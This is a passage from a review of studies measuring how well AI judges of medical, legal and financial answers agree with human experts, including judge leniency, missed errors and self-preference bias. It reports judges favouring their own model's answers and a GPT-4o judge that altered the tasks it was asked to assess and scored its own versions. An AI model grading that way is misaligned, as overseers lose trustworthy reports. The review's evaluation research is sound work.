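The error-finding test comes closest to a safety check. Two oncologists marked errors in the letters, and a section counted as faulty if either of them found a major or critical error. The judge with the highest recall caught 90% of the faulty sections and missed 10%. At the other extreme, MedGemma caught only 13% with the same type of prompt.

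The judge with the highest recall had the lowest AC1, 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84, because it raised so many false alarms. A hospital that chose its judge by AC1 would have rejected the one that caught the most errors, which is the same problem as in the 100-answer example. But false alarms do take up clinicians' time, because a clinician has to read every flagged section.

Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges' ratings diverged most from the experts' on items where the experts were unanimous. This is partly due to the measure they used, which compares the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of the experts'. If all four experts give a summary 4, a judge's 5 overlaps with none of their ratings, but if the experts give 3, 4, 4 and 5, the same 5 overlaps with one of them. Measured in points, the judges' average error was slightly smaller when the experts agreed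 more. The result therefore shows that judges can depart from the experts even when the experts agree with one another, but not that judges make their biggest mistakes on clear cases.

Changing the prompt did not reliably improve the models' judgments. Adding the detailed rules from the human raters' training made every model's ratings worse. Adding examples improved some models' ratings and helped all of them choose between summaries, but it made one model much worse at finding errors. No prompt improved any model in all three formats, and letting three models vote gave no clear advantage. A hospital that has tested a judge on ratings therefore needs to test it separately before using it to screen for errors.

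The audit covers one hospital, one language and only 35 pairs of discharge summaries. Each format used different texts, so differences between formats may partly be due to the texts. The audit left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini because European hospitals often can't send patient records to outside companies. All six judges date from 2025 and some ran in compressed form, so the best models available in late 2026 might do considerably better. The results are most useful to hospitals that would have to run a judge on their own computers. Pakull and colleagues recommend that these hospitals use a judge to select texts for clinicians to review, but not rely on the judge alone.

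### When clinicians disagree

All these studies treat clinicians' verdicts as the standard, but clinicians often disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 clinicians in Belgium checked GPT-4o's summaries of the same 30 discharge letters by answering 94 yes-or-no questions about each summary's layout and content. The median kappa between two clinicians was only 0.36, and some pairs were as low as 0.07, although the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.945.

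Deschepper and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the layout questions, where nearly everyone answered "yes". Averaging could also explain it. If one rater's reliability is 0.36, a standard formula gives the average of 31 raters a reliability of (31 × 0.36) / (1 + 30 × 0.36) = 0.95. A large panel can therefore provide a stable standard even if its members often disagree. A developer who compares a judge with one or two clinicians has a less stable standard.

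Agreement was weakest on the medication section, which also had the most hallucinations. The omission of a blood thinner would be an error in this section, so a single clinician's verdict may be an especially poor standard here.

Weak agreement among experts can also make a judge look better than it is. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, asked four medical experts to choose the better summary in each of 246 pairs or call a tie. All four agreed on only 19% of the pairs. The judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, matched at least one expert 83% of the time, which the abstract presents as alignment with expert judgement. The judge matched the majority only about 51% of the time.

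Guessing at random among the three options would match at least one of the four experts on at least 60% of the pairs. A guess has a one in three chance of matching when the experts are unanimous and at least a two in three chance when they disagree, because they have then chosen at least two of the options. Chen and colleagues also had two people without medical training judge the simpler summaries. GPT-4 agreed with them on 64% of these pairs and with the experts on 51%, so its preferences were closer to a layperson's.

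In the eConsult study, when the AI's reply agreed with the specialist's, one doctor preferred the AI's in 82% of cases and another in only 13%. One doctor liked the AI's clearer layout, while another valued the specialists' attention to things like the patient's insurance. A judge that fails to predict these preferences isn't necessarily unsafe. Disagreement about whether to start a drug is more serious, and averaging the votes doesn't show who was right.

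Clinicians can also agree with each other and be wrong. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases where both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If a judge were as good as this system, some of its disagreements with clinicians would be the clinicians' mistakes, and kappa would understate its quality.

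But the Microsoft study tested diagnosis, and a system that diagnoses well may still be poor at noticing what a summary has left out. Its cases also had known answers, so the researchers could score the AI and the physicians against the same independent standard. Drug interactions can also have known answers, since a pharmacology reference can settle whether ibuprofen is risky with warfarin. No reference can settle whether a discharge summary is thorough enough for a family doctor, so the best available standard is a panel of the doctors who would use it.

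## How far judge scores agree with lawyers and finance professionals

When a clinician and an automated judge disagree about a summary, there is often no way to prove either right. More questions have a definite answer in law and finance than in medicine, such as whether a statute is in force or a sum is correct. But faithfulness, relevancy and summary scores do not test most of these points, and the studies that compare automated judges with legal and financial experts are mostly small.

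### What a lawyer checks

Wales replaced section 21 of the Housing Act 1988 in December 2022, and a landlord there now usually has to give six months' notice to end a tenancy when the tenant has done nothing wrong. Suppose a landlord in Cardiff asks how to do this, and the system retrieves a 2021 guide for England and Wales. Relying on the guide, the assistant wrongly replies that the landlord must give two months' notice under section 21. The guide supports the reply, so faithfulness is 1.0, and the reply addresses the question, so relevancy is also high. A summary of the guide that gave the same advice would count as accurate.

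A lawyer would check four things about the authority cited:

- whether it exists
- whether it is still in force
- whether it applies in this jurisdiction
- whether it supports the proposition

Section 21 exists, but in Cardiff it fails the second and third checks. The faithfulness metric comes closest to making the fourth check, but it compares the reply with the retrieved guide, not with the statute. If the guide wrongly said that the tenant must leave when the notice expires, the assistant could repeat this without lowering its score, even though section 21 only ever let a landlord ask a court for possession.

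*LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legal AI systems, includes the right jurisdiction and date among the requirements for legal search and describes systems that check both before answering. Failures of the fourth check are common. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools. The main problem was that answers cited real sources that didn't support them. Those tools date from about 2024, so current rates may be lower.

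Lawyers also need to check test data. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) re-examined a public dataset of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights. The dataset labelled 5,263 cases as "no violation", but only 1,143 belonged in that category. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the court had declined to rule on the merits. An automated judge that matched the original labels perfectly would have been wrong about most of the 5,263 cases.

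### An exam marked twice

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on the same case, with access to statutes and past rulings. The official exam committee marked the drafts out of 100. A GPT-4o judge, told to be as critical as a senior judge, also marked them using criteria from the committee's documents.

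| Model | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three drafts and GPT-4o passed them comfortably. The two were much closer on style and language, which counted for only 10 points. They differed most on the legal provisions, where GPT-4o gave all three drafts the same near-perfect mark. Claude cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 relied on rulings that had little to do with the case and addressed a problem that wasn't in it. Bielik, a small Polish model, only repeated provisions that were already in the exam paper.

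The committee members admitted that the drafts had looked convincing at first. They found the faults on closer reading, while GPT-4o's feedback was mostly superficial.

GPT-4o's totals correlate with the committee's at 0.80 because both put Bielik last, but that figure doesn't reflect how much more lenient GPT-4o was. GPT-4o put Bielik only 3 points behind GPT-4.1, while the committee put it 29 points behind, and GPT-4o's average was 63 points higher than the committee's. Three pairs of totals are far too few for a meaningful correlation, but a larger study could report a similar figure for an equally lenient judge.

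The study covers one case and three drafts, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model. The committee also knew that AI had written the drafts, although its members said the drafts were so poor that this made no difference. The paper is unclear about what GPT-4o was given. One part mentions only the criteria and the draft, but another says that GPT-4o also received the correct legal analysis. If it did, it failed at an easier task than reference-free judging.

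The models did much better on formalities. In 101 real cases, with correct values checked by hand by a researcher, GPT-4.1 was right 98.6% of the time on yes-or-no facts, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal, and 98.1% of the time on details such as dates and fees. These checks look suitable for automation, but average accuracy can still hide important errors. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so a model could miss every late appeal and still be 96% accurate on that point.

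### Checking claims against legislation

Das and colleagues tested the checking step that a faithfulness score depends on. Their dataset, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 317 questions with answers about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers, and one legal expert reviewed them. The RefChecker tool split 152 of the answers into 968 claims, and the expert judged 838 of them (87%) valid. The paper also reports that at least 98% of the extracted claims were valid, but it bases that figure on only 851 claims.

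The expert then recorded whether the legal text supported each valid claim, contradicted it or did neither. RefChecker did the same, using a 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Expert's verdict | Claims | RefChecker agreed, GDPR | RefChecker agreed, civil code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 579 | 73% | 82% |
| Neither | 228 | 72% | 62% |
| Contradicted | 31 | 14% | 33% |

RefChecker caught only nine of the 31 contradictions, and most of the claims it flagged as contradictions were not. Confusing "contradicted" with "neither" wouldn't affect a faithfulness score, which counts both as unsupported. Accepting an unsupported claim is more serious. The published figures imply that RefChecker accepted about a quarter of the claims the expert had found contradicted or unsupported. It also rejected about a fifth of the supported ones. A current model would probably do better, but the study doesn't show by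 how much.

The same dataset shows that reference-free and reference-based scores can differ widely. One assistant combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. On the civil code, the retrieved text supported 98.1% of its claims, but the expert-reviewed answers supported only 66.4%. On the GDPR, the figures were 90.9% and 49.6%.

The reference answers didn't support some of the GDPR claims, but nearly all of those claims followed from a relevant passage. Das and colleagues count them as incorrect and suggest that the models misread or overgeneralised the passages. Some may be true details that the reference answers left out, so the real error rate is probably lower than these figures. The tool that produced both scores relies on RefChecker, so RefChecker's mistakes affect both.

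ClaimRAG-LAW provides little evidence about the Cardiff landlord's problem, because only three of its 317 questions depend on the jurisdiction or the date. Another 13 contain a false premise, such as a client's mistaken belief about the law.

Namazov and colleagues tested model judges on a different legal task. A lawyer and two automated methods each picked out passages from ten human rights cases, giving 30 sets. A second legal expert and three open-weight models from 2024 or earlier then decided whether each set supported a finding that the state had violated someone's rights, and whether it was enough to establish the violation.

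Cohen's kappa between the models and the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, depending on the model, question and prompt. Of the 18 confidence intervals, 16 included zero, which is the agreement expected by chance. But the best result had an interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so the sample is too small to rule out good agreement. The study tests whether models can assess reasons taken from a case file, which is only part of assessing legal advice.

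### One set of ratings, several statistics

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges for Bloomberg Law's research products on 117 real, anonymised queries, including some from practising attorneys and librarians. Human raters and six models rated the relevance of retrieved passages from 1 to 4. The table shows three of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Judge | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC2 | Rank correlation |
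|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

AC2 extends AC1 to rating scales by giving partial credit for near misses. With the weights used here, ratings one point apart count as 8/9 of a match, and ratings two points apart count as 5/9. Basic kappa gives no partial credit. GPT-4o's AC2 of 0.78 means that its ratings were usually close to the human ones, while its kappa of 0.35 means that they often weren't identical. Close ratings are good enough for ordering search results, but one point matters a great deal if 3 means "safe to send" and 2 means "send to a lawyer".

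Llama 2 put the passages in roughly the same order as the human raters, but it matched their ratings only 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from picking ratings at random. A developer could use it to rank passages but not to decide which ones pass.

Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 over Krippendorff's alpha when most items get the same rating. This is reasonable for relevance, but the most lopsided ratings in their data were for hallucinations. AC1 can be very high for a judge that never flags anything, as the earlier example of 100 medical answers showed, and AC2 has the same weakness. AC2 is therefore a poor choice for the errors that a law firm most needs to catch, unless the developer also reports how many of those errors the judge found.

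The study then used GPT-4o to compare two research assistants. It rated the newer one higher for relevance, completeness and correctness, but the older one higher for readability and keeping to its sources. A developer who looked only at a score like faithfulness might therefore have chosen the assistant rated lower for correctness.

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed that these differences were unlikely to be due to chance. But the test compares GPT-4o's ratings with each other, so it can't show whether lawyers would agree with them. The published agreement figures cover search relevance, not the quality of answers.

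### Permit conditions for the wrong plant

A legal rule can be real, in force and on the right topic but apply to someone else. The Dutch screening system in *Automated Call for Action* had this problem. For each incident at two coke plants owned by the same steelmaker, it retrieves permit conditions and reports which ones may be relevant. Some conditions apply to only one plant, and the wording for the two is similar. The researchers removed eight revoked conditions by hand before the test, so the test did not show whether the system could tell which conditions were still in force.

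The researchers tried four search methods on 74 incidents and computed Ragas scores with an open-weight judge, gpt-oss-120b. They scored the faithfulness of the legal sections against the permit conditions alone, and the faithfulness of the whole report against all the evidence.

| Search method | Faithfulness, legal sections | Faithfulness, whole report | Answer relevancy | Rubric total (of 12) | Reports citing the wrong plant's conditions |
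|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning, 3 conditions | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 10.79 | 29.7% |
| Meaning and keywords, 8 conditions | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 10.55 | 58.1% |
| The same, with re-ranking | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 10.78 | 47.3% |
| The same, with re-ranking by plant | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 11.29 | 0% |

Faithfulness scores for the whole report varied by less than 0.04 across the four methods, and rescoring the same reports could change a Ragas score by up to 0.03. Answer relevancy was highest for a method that cited the wrong plant in 30% of reports. Faithfulness scores for the legal sections ranked the best method first but the second-best last.

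The researchers point out that Ragas doesn't assess whether a report makes a coherent legal argument or admits the limits of its evidence. They therefore added a rubric with four parts, each marked from 1 to 3:

- whether each legal claim cites a retrieved condition that applies to the right plant
- whether the report connects the evidence to its legal points
- whether it avoids claiming more than the measurements can show
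- whether it identifies the missing evidence

The third part deals with a legal mistake that is easy to make, inferring a permit breach from public air monitors. The permits limit what leaves the chimney, but the monitors measure the surrounding air, up to about 4 km away. A report that made this inference would be unsound even if it quoted every reading correctly.

The method that cited the wrong plant in more than half of its reports still scored 10.55 out of 12 on the rubric, because good marks on the other parts made up for the error. The problem became obvious only when the researchers ran a separate scope check. They labelled each condition with the plant it applied to, using the names and codes in its text, and had the judge flag any report that cited a condition for the other plant.

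The 0% result is partly due to the design of the best method, which used the same labels to move the other plant's conditions down the list. It doesn't show that the reports cited the right conditions for the incident. The study shows that a scope check can find errors that the scores don't reflect, but it doesn't measure agreement with legal experts. No inspector rated the reports, and the researchers found no public record of which incidents inspectors had thought worth investigating.

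The system also recommends whether the authorities should open a formal investigation. In a single run with each model, GPT-5-mini recommended an investigation and GPT-5.1 rated the evidence inconclusive, although their incident reports had similar rubric totals (11.35 and 11.15). Chance may explain the difference, but neither the Ragas scores nor the rubric assessed the recommendation, which is the part an inspector would act on.

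### What a finance professional checks

Suppose a client asks an assistant whether to put £20,000 into a fund. The fund's factsheet says that it grew by 5% a year over the past five years. The assistant recommends the fund and says that at this rate the money would be worth £25,000 in another five years. A finance professional would check at least four things:

- **Arithmetic.** Growth compounds, so the figure should be about £25,500.
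- **Dates.** The factsheet may be two years old, and the fund may have lost money since then.
- **Suitability.** The client may need the money next spring or have expensive credit card debt.
- **Disclosures.** The reply mentions neither the fund's charges nor the risk of losing money.

A faithfulness judge that did the calculation should reject the £25,000. But it would accept the 5% growth figure, and nothing in its instructions would lead it to look for the other three problems. A relevancy judge would probably score the reply highly because it answers the client's question.

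A script can do the calculation, as in De Jesus's pipeline for banks, and can reject documents older than a set date. To check disclosures, someone has to list the statements each type of advice must include, and a score based on that list is no longer reference-free. Suitability is the hardest to automate, because the assistant needs facts about the client that may not be in the question or the source. Even when it has them, it may barely use them, as Ross and Lo found.

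Compliance can also get worse during a conversation. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CNFinBench, a set of 29 types of financial task, some of which cover rules on verifying customers' identities and reporting suspicious transactions. Language models drafted 70% of the questions, and senior financial experts wrote the rest. Judges with a rubric for each task scored 22 models, which did well on applied work but less well on the rules. In conversations where an attacker kept pressing for something improper, violations rose by an average of 159% in the second round, so a bank that scored only first replies would miss most of them.

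### Grading financial models with and without a rubric

In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge gains from expert guidance. They asked finance professionals and AI agents to build financial models in Excel, for example to value a company or plan a takeover. Experts graded ten of the tasks, which had taken the professionals 18 hours each on average. Grading took the experts more than two and a half hours per task, with rubrics of up to 140 criteria designed by a finance professional.

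Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as the judge and could read the spreadsheets and look up company filings. In one version it had the experts' rubrics, and in the other it had only a rough scoring guide by someone without financial expertise. Its scores correlated with the experts' grades at 0.62 with the rubrics and 0.20 with the rough guide. If these are Pearson correlations, the judge's scores accounted for about 38% of the variation in the experts' grades with the rubrics and 4% with the rough guide.

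This is a large improvement, but a rubric is a list of required points, so the score with the better result is reference-based. The rubrics were also more detailed and more expert than the rough guide, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. Even with the rubrics, the judge gave the agents higher grades than the experts did. Krumdick and colleagues left Sonnet 4.6's own work out of one analysis because the judge clearly favoured it.

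The rubrics also treat errors more sensibly than a faithfulness score does. Before any detailed marking, a financial model fails if it uses improper data sources, takes figures from the wrong fiscal period or contains typed-in numbers and no formulas. After that, errors that would take a person longer to fix lose more marks. This suits financial models, where a mistake of one percentage point in the discount rate can change a valuation by hundreds of millions of dollars.

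Average grades can still be misleading. On average, the experts gave the professionals 77%, GPT-5.4 71% and Claude Opus 4.6 62%. They also thought six of Opus's ten models would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the professionals'. A manager deciding whether to use Opus would probably find that count more useful than the average.

### Preferences for personalised advice

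The tasks in FrontierFinance are analysts' work. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to client advice in *Fund2Persona*. They built AI advisers that imitate the managers of real funds and had them talk to 50 simulated investors, whose profiles drew on a dataset of customers' transactions. GPT-5.4 Mini judged which of two advisers gave better advice.

Fifteen people then each made the same kind of choice for ten pairs and agreed with the judge 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a second task, people and the judge picked which of five commentaries was closest to what the fund's manager had written. They chose the same one 52.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.57 on the advice and 0.41 on the commentaries.

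The result for advice is encouraging because the judge had no reference answer. But only five of the 15 evaluators worked in finance. The other ten had investment experience and came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The study reports a single figure for all 15, equivalent to agreeing with the judge on 118 of 150 pairs. The figure would be the same if the professionals had agreed with the judge on only 25 of their 50 pairs, no better than chance, and the others on 93 of their 100.

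The judge and the evaluators also compared the two advisers' replies without assessing whether either was suitable. They could therefore agree on the better reply even when both were bad, for example if both advisers recommended shares to someone who needed the money soon. Park and colleagues call the study a pilot evaluation and acknowledge that no licensed financial adviser has assessed the system.

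### Comparing the evidence with medicine

The table sets the legal and financial studies beside the Mayo Clinic study of surgical patients, one of the larger medical ones.

| Study | Material behind the agreement figures | Human assessors | Real client or patient questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaco and colleagues (medicine) | 1,285 exchanges | Two doctors, with a third for some disagreements | Yes |
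| Karp and colleagues (law) | 3 draft judgments | Official exam committee | No, an exam case |
| Das and colleagues (law) | 838 claims | One legal expert | No, GPT-4 wrote them |
| Namazov and colleagues (law) | 30 sets of passages | One legal expert | No, court cases |
| Pradhan and colleagues (law) | Search results for 117 queries | Human raters, qualifications not stated | Yes |
| Krumdick and colleagues (finance) | Work on 10 tasks | Finance experts | No, tasks written for the test |
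| Park and colleagues (finance) | 150 choices on advice | Five finance professionals and ten people with investment experience | No, simulated investors |

The legal and financial evidence is weaker than the medical evidence. The Polish committee was as well qualified as any group of experts in the medical studies, but it marked only three drafts. ClaimRAG-LAW has hundreds of expert verdicts, but they all come from one person, so we can't tell how often another lawyer would have disagreed. The Bloomberg Law study is the only one of the six that uses real users' questions, but its agreement figures are for search results.

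None of the six studies reports what share of harmful errors the judge caught. The Mayo Clinic study didn't either, but it showed that the judge passed about 10% of the answers that doctors rejected. The six studies give a law firm or bank no comparable figure for its own assistant's advice.

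## Errors that judges systematically miss

When a judge passes a bad answer because it lacks information about a drug interaction, a newer model may help, but it won't if the problem is that the judge has no record of what the patient takes.

### Judging without the correct answer

A judge with no expert answer has to work out the correct answer itself. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) makes this step explicit by having the judge answer the question first and then use its answer as the reference. Judging improved where the judge's answer was right and got worse where it was wrong, because the judge then penalised correct answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) also found that judges graded poorly on questions they could not answer. This is bad for safety because assistants are also most likely to get hard questions wrong.

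Expert guidance helps, as the expert rubrics did in the FrontierFinance study. In law, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave a judge the official answer to each question and had it mark GPT-4o's answers. Two of the paper's authors marked the same answers. The judge passed only about 3% of the answers they considered wrong, but it rejected 15% of those they considered right, sometimes because a correct answer was vague. The study didn't test the judge without the official answers, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

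A judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that this often happens when the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. This could matter for the landlord in Cardiff, because a lawyer's reference answer would give the current six months' notice, but many of the texts a judge learned from would still give two.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares the effects of a judge's information and its ability. Three judges assessed the same items with and without the source text. The paper reports their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by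 0.188, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

A faithfulness judge already has the source, so it cannot gain in this way. But the same reasoning applies to anything else an expert would consult, such as a drug-interaction database or the patient's medicine list. The benchmarks covered general text, not professional advice. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed, so the measurements are more convincing than the theory.

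Giving a judge more information can make it less precise. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, giving the judge the source improved its precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that improvement. A good summary can differ from the reference in many ways, and the judge may have treated harmless differences as faults. A hospital that gives its judge one doctor's discharge summary as a model could have the same problem.

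### A metric as another model of the task

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general argument against scoring without a reference:

1. A system that writes translations or summaries takes a source x and looks for the output y that it scores highest.
2. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also scores an output using only the source and the output.
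3. The metric could therefore act as a writing system itself, by searching for the output with the highest score.
4. That output is perfect according to the metric, so a better one, even by a human expert, can't score higher and may score lower.

In symbols, the metric's favourite output is

y′ = argmax M(x, y)

where the search runs over all possible outputs y. A reference-based metric also depends on the expert's text, which the writing system can't see, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

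Deutsch and colleagues tested two translation metrics and one summary metric. They searched for outputs that each metric scored highly, then measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled them. This resemblance correlated with the metrics' scores at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88 on average. In one example, a German sentence says that a man has a bad hangover, using a word that also means "tomcat". One metric gave the correct translation −1.6 and the mistranslation "he has only one powerful cat" −0.4, where higher is better. In German-to-English translation, that metric scored all but one of the systems above the human translators.

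These metrics are older than today's judges, and the tests covered only translation and news summaries. Nobody rated the outputs the metrics scored highest by hand. A 2021 study by Agrawal and colleagues found no evidence that one of these metrics ranked systems too highly because they resembled it. Deutsch and colleagues reply that a bias can exist without having changed those rankings.

The argument applies well to the faithfulness formula, which gives a perfect score to a word-for-word quotation from the leaflet and 0 to the pharmacist's warning about warfarin, which draws on outside knowledge. Deutsch and colleagues accept that a reference adds little for checking only whether a text is faithful to its source. They recommend using such scores to diagnose a system's behaviour, not to measure how good it is.

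The argument is weaker for a language model that grades answers by following instructions. Some output would still get its highest score, but that output need not resemble what the same model would write. A model may spot a mistake that it would have made itself, just as people find errors when they reread their own work. Researchers therefore have to test whether judges favour their own writing.

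Retrieval also helps when it gives the judge information the assistant didn't have. If the judge can search a drug-interaction database that the assistant can't, the judge's score depends on more than the question, the source and the answer, so the second step of the argument fails. If both search the same database, the argument applies again with the database counted as part of the source, and a gap in the database can mislead both.

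Giving the judge tools may not be enough. In the FrontierFinance test, Krumdick and colleagues gave the judge the same tools with and without the expert rubric, and it did much worse without the rubric. Perhaps the judge could use the tools to get facts but not to learn which faults matter to a finance professional.

### Self-preference

If a judge gives its own model's answers high scores, the answers may simply be good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate quality from favouritism by comparing the judge's scores with human ratings. In simplified form, their statistical model is

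Judge's score = a + b × human rating + g × own + f × family

Here "own" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. The number g is the self-bias, the extra credit a judge gives its own answer over an equally good one, and f is the family bias. The full model also allows for differences in leniency between judges and for differences between the qualities rated.

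Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts. The same models then judged the answers on six qualities, including completeness, correctness and faithfulness, and three trained annotators rated each answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

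The bias was about 0.02, in data where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. A bias that small can change which of two good assistants ranks first, but it can't explain large errors. For example, GPT-4o gave its most generous mark for the Polish exam drafts to Claude's draft, not to the one by GPT-4.1, a related model.

The results held up when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, replaced the human ratings with other models' scores or removed the two weakest models. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the estimates of how large the biases are are out of date, but the method is still useful for testing current judges.

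The study provides less evidence about a more dangerous possibility, that a judge and an assistant make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that a GPT judge may give high scores to GPT-written text containing errors that GPT models tend not to recognise. In *Play Favorites*, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-bias on correctness than on most other qualities, which is consistent with shared mistakes but doesn't prove them. The annotators were trained in the rating rules, not in medicine or law. If they and the judge both overlooked a wrong dose, the method would record agreement.

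### Fluent answers and missing law

An answer can also pass because it sounds careful. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. One retrieved passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but the assistant replied that it could not determine the cost from the passages. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

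Li and colleagues describe similar problems in healthcare studies. Judges rewarded fluent text despite its factual errors, and they mistook clear organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for expertise. The Polish exam drafts misled GPT-4o in the same way, and at first they also misled the human committee.

Length bias may be less of a problem than it seems. In *Play Favorites*, judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared once the analysis took human ratings into account. The human annotators often thought the longer answers were better too.

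Sometimes a judge finds a fault and passes the answer anyway. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that never cited section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro both noted the omission but still classed the answer as having a correct conclusion and acceptable reasoning. One human examiner criticised the omission, while another thought the provision was implicit.

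This is only one answer, but it shows a problem that more legal knowledge wouldn't solve. Both models identified the missing provision. They lacked a rule for how much its absence should matter, and even the examiners didn't agree on one.

### Small changes in clinical wording

The original study presents the fall in Claude Opus 4.6's kappa on altered medical concepts differently from the healthcare review, where it looks like a collapse.

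In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients to test an assistant that helps choose antidepressants. A judge checked whether each patient's words correctly expressed the facts in their medical profile. To make the task harder, the researchers replaced 292 of 1,786 concepts with similar but clinically different ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension". Two human annotators, a nurse and a psychology graduate, checked the same concepts.

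| | Kappa, all concepts | Kappa, altered concepts | F1 for "inaccurate", altered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two annotators | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Between judge and annotators | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.87 |

The annotators' agreement with each other fell almost as far as the judge's agreement with them. Much of the fall comes from how kappa corrects for chance, because most of the altered concepts had the same correct label, "inaccurate". The published figures imply that the judge and the annotators agreed on about 78% of these concepts, compared with about 72% expected by chance. Subtle substitutions are therefore hard to check, but the judge did about as well as a person.

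The judge did worse on invented details. The annotators found 109 statements with no basis in the patient's profile, mostly passing mentions of minor symptoms or medicines such as ibuprofen. The judge flagged 76 statements, and its F1 of 0.58 implies that it caught only about half of the annotators' 109. The F1 between the annotators was 0.75. An unrecorded painkiller may matter little in a simulated conversation, but taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises a real patient's risk of serious bleeding.

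*WER is Unaware* (2025) found that judges also had trouble with small errors in transcripts of conversations with patients. Models had to decide whether each error had no effect, a minimal effect or a significant effect on the clinical meaning. Most of the better models reliably identified errors with no effect or a significant effect, but struggled with minimal effects. On the 50 test items, the judge's kappa was 0.71 with one clinician and 0.50 with another, so the boundary was probably unclear to people too.

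### Invented flaws and altered tasks

Judges can also report errors that don't exist. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document, its false reports rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An assistant that gives the Cardiff landlord the correct notice period could therefore lose marks if the judge has the outdated guide.

Telling the judge what the answer was required to do cut false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other single input. In another test, numbering the source's sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint reduced the count from 3.36 to 2.88. The citations also let a lawyer or clinician check each complaint quickly.

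False complaints are most harmful when an assistant acts on them. In a test of how well an assistant follows instructions, a judge that hadn't seen the instructions gave feedback on the assistant's work. After the assistant revised it, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the assistant to revise without giving it feedback, the share rose to 87%.

A judge may change the question it was given. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 study of clinical trial design in which a prototype based on GPT-4o, asked to evaluate matching tasks, altered the problems and then solved its own versions. The resulting score looks normal, so someone has to read the judge's explanation to find out what it assessed.

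### Tests with planted errors

Serious errors are usually rare, and experts can miss them. Researchers therefore plant errors in otherwise normal material so they know which items a judge should flag.

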